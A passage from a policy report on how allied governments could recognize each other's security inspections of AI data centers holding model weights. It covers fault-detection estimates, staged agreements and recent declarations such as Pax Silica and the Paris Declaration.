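| None | 0.9% | $56 million |
| Only 1% of sites have a serious fault | 0.18% | $278 million |
| The host misses half of all faults | 2.25% | $22 million |
| The host never reports this kind of fault | 4.5% | $11 million |
| The accepting state misses only faults that the host also misses | 0.5% | $100 million |

If thieves exploited one undetected fault in twenty, an average loss of $56 million per fault would correspond to about $1.1 billion per theft. In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, so a second inspection is probably worth its price at a site that stores the newest models.

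Older weights are worth less. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. If the loss were measured by replacement cost, a model that cost $2 billion to train would fall below the $1.1 billion limit in roughly that time. But replacement cost leaves out the harm thieves could do with the model, which may not shrink as quickly.

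The table's last row shows what happens when both teams use the same checklist and overlook the same things. The second visit finds fewer new faults, so it is easier to justify dropping it, but the sites are less secure than they appear. Even with both inspections, the chance of an undetected fault is 0.5 percent, five times as high as with independent teams. Governments in that position would do better to replace the second inspection with a different kind of check, such as a team that tries to break into the site's network without following the checklist.

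Coordination would make the sample visits more useful, though the partners would have to share what they found. If four partners each choose 10 percent of a host's sites at random, about a third of the sites receive at least one foreign visit in a year. If they choose different sites, 40 percent do, and every site can receive a visit about every two and a half years.

### How AI data centers differ from the precedents

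Stolen weights cannot be recalled, so suspending recognition after a theft protects only the models that the thieves have not yet copied. Governments could therefore make recognition depend on what a site stores, accepting the host government's inspections for sites that run older or freely downloadable models and continuing to do their own at sites with the newest weights. Because a model can be moved between buildings in hours, the operator would need permission before loading a more sensitive model onto a site that only the host had inspected.

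Recognizing inspections by risk level would save the least work at the most important sites, and the medicines agreement has the same limit. But the most valuable models may go to the closest allies, so the accepting state would still inspect the partners it trusts most.

Hardware, networks and methods of attack can change within months, so the technical details of an AI data-center agreement belong in manuals that officials can revise themselves, as in aviation. The agreement could also let any member add an urgent requirement. All inspectors would apply it within 30 days, and it would lapse after six months unless the other members confirmed it. Operators would dislike the uncertainty, and some parliaments would object to a foreign agency setting even temporary rules on their territory. But without this power, a member that learned of a new threat might have to suspend recognition, which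 would be more disruptive.

The host also has less incentive to be strict about data centers than about medicines or aviation. Patients in Portugal take many of the medicines that Portuguese inspectors check, and a careless aviation authority endangers its own country's passengers. A theft at Sines would hurt an American company first, while strict inspections might drive the next data center to another country. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe monitoring by networks of officials mainly as a way to calm fears of such a race to the bottom.

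Random visits would take a long time to expose a lenient host, because they would turn up missed faults too rarely for any government to tell a weak inspectorate from a competent one. Suppose Portugal is one of the five states in the example, so partners make about three visits a year to its eight sites. If Portugal's inspectors missed half of all serious faults, the visitors would find a missed fault about once every 14 years, compared with about once every 35 years if the inspectors missed only 20 percent.

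Partners could get an answer sooner by planting faults. With the operator's consent, they could install something harmless, such as an unregistered server or an unused remote connection, shortly before the host's inspection. Inspectors who miss 20 percent of faults would find about 16 of 20 planted ones, and inspectors who miss half would find about 10. This would test the inspectors' skill, but not whether they would report a connection that their own intelligence service had installed.

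Joint teams could help with that, because a visiting inspector sees what the host's staff leave out of their report. But they would also let in some of the visitors whom recognition was meant to keep out. Using joint teams only at the most sensitive sites would limit this problem.

In aviation and medicines, each side wants access to the other's market, so each has something to offer. AI data centers differ because the United States controls the supply of most advanced chips. It may see little reason to accept a foreign inspection when it can demand its own as a condition of sale. Nicolaidis and Shaffer observe that the United States often applies its law abroad without consulting anyone, partly because it has the power to do so.

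The electrical-safety annex of the 1998 agreement shows what can happen when one side has little to gain. No American group pressed for the annex, and a European Commission official considered it unbalanced because American firms did not need such assessments for their own sales. The US workplace-safety agency was therefore under little pressure to accept laboratories chosen by European governments. For data centers, American cloud companies could apply that pressure, since mutual recognition would leave them with fewer inspection teams to host. The US government would also benefit from inspectors who can search a site under the host's law.

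American leverage may not last. Egan reports that some close allies are calling for computing capacity that does not depend on the United States, and warns that restrictive controls could encourage rival supply chains. An agreement that gave allies something in return might survive the loss of that leverage.

Allies would still be exposed to American politics, as the dispute over Gulfstream jets showed. An agreement could limit suspensions to security grounds and require the suspending state to show its evidence to the other members, but it could not stop a president from withholding chips for other reasons.

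### An agreement in stages

Governments could start with the parts that require the least trust and continue only if the results justified it. They would first write a common checklist for security inspections. It could build on NIST 800-53 and add a short supplement on management networks, firmware, checkpoints and limits on outgoing data. For each item, the checklist should state what evidence an inspector needs to record a pass. It should not cover ownership or foreign law.

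Joint inspections would then test the checklist. Two national teams would visit the same volunteer site and write their reports separately before comparing them. If they disagreed about whether a network was isolated, either the checklist's wording was unclear or one team needed more training. Agreement would be encouraging but could mean that both teams had missed the same fault, so a third team should attack a few sites using its own methods.

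If the joint inspections went well, the partners would audit each other's inspectorates. They could copy features of the medicines agreement, including a fixed list of indicators, a deadline for each assessment and a confidentiality commitment before anyone shared reports. Five states would need 20 assessments if each audited every other state separately, but mixed teams acting for the whole group could cover all the states in five. The auditors should check whether inspectors have a legal right to enter sites, whether the inspectorate has enough specialists, and how independent it is from the agencies that attract investment or gather intelligence.

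The United States would first have to create an inspectorate, much as NIST created its laboratory program in the 1990s, and that inspectorate would have to pass the same audit as the others. If the group exempted the United States, it would have one-way recognition, and its other members would have less reason to maintain demanding inspections.

Recognition would begin with security findings at lower-risk sites. The accepting state would treat the host's factual findings as its own but would still decide which models a company may store there. Chip counts and building checks could come first because they depend least on judgment, and network security could follow once the joint inspections showed consistent results. Safety findings should come later, when governments' tests of the same model agree more reliably. Until then, governments could use each other's safety findings as evidence.

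Suspension would have to take effect within hours. A state should be able to suspend a site or a whole inspectorate immediately and explain its reasons afterward, as aviation authorities can in an emergency. The operator would stop loading new weights at once, and the accepting state would decide within perhaps 30 days whether the existing copies also had to be removed. An immediate shutdown could do more harm than the fault if hospitals or banks depended on the site, so it should require stronger evidence than a suspension.

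The agreement should also protect hosts that report their own failures. If Portugal promptly reported a serious fault at Sines, its partners could suspend recognition for that site alone, but they could suspend recognition of its whole inspectorate if it concealed the fault. This would give Portuguese officials a clear reason to report, which the American customer rule of November 2026 does not.

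All this would probably take several years, since the allies, unlike the FDA, would have no existing audit method to borrow.

### Pax Silica and other possible starting points

The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the American-led supply-chain group, mentions data centers only once, as part of the "trusted information networks" that its signatories "seek to build and deploy". The signatories also say that cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is important, and that they intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate". The declaration does not define a trusted data center, set a security standard, or mention inspections, so a signatory could refuse every foreign inspection without violating it.

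The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is more specific. It sets out a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These include information and communications systems, which presumably cover AI data centers. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national policies. The US State Department described the result as "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But inspectors would need to know how well a site has to protect its technology and infrastructure, and the baseline only identifies what governments should protect.

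One of the five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience, and it could draft a common checklist without any new law. Radar Digital notes that the Pax Silica declaration lacks the legal force of a treaty and that specific measures depend on later decisions. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the United States combining the declaration with separate bilateral agreements. Under that structure, it would be easier for the United States to recognize one ally's inspections than for five allies to recognize each other's. Canada, an obvious candidate for an early agreement, is not a member.

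Pax Silica's funding is currently intended for supply chains rather than data-center inspections. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department plans to put $250 million into a fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system that would use cryptography to verify cargo shipments, starting in Panama. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the contract. If such a system covered AI chips, inspectors could compare its records with the chips they counted at a data center.

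A different group of governments has made firmer promises about testing models. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adopted on November 9, commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. That wording allows a government to accept an ally's standard but does not require it to.

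Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain signed the declaration, as did nine companies, including Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States and Portugal did not sign. The declaration has no provisions on inspecting data centers, but comparable test results would help with the safety part of a later agreement. Only Britain and Japan signed both this declaration and the one in San Francisco, so they are well placed to connect the two efforts.

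Among think-tank proposals, Egan's comes closest to suggesting which countries should start. Egan recommends that the United States use AUKUS to make Britain and Australia trusted partners in frontier AI, and work through standards bodies to strengthen data-center security. Britain and Australia have already changed their export controls to meet US requirements, so they would have less to do than most allies. However, none of Egan's six main recommendations is an inspection agreement, and AUKUS has given its members no experience of auditing one another's data-center inspectors.

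Belfield's proposed international agency would begin with model evaluations and safeguards, then monitor compliance, and try out data-center inspections only in its fifth phase, almost the reverse of a security-first sequence. That order makes sense for a worldwide body, because model-testing institutes already cooperate and many states would resist foreign inspectors. A few close allies could reasonably start by inspecting buildings, because two teams can more easily agree on what they find there.

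Belfield's separate plan for controlling chips offers allies a more useful starting point. Under the plan, every advanced chip would first get a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Records of who has held each chip and random audits would follow. Allies could set up a shared registry before agreeing to recognize each other's inspections, so their inspectors would at least count chips against the same list.
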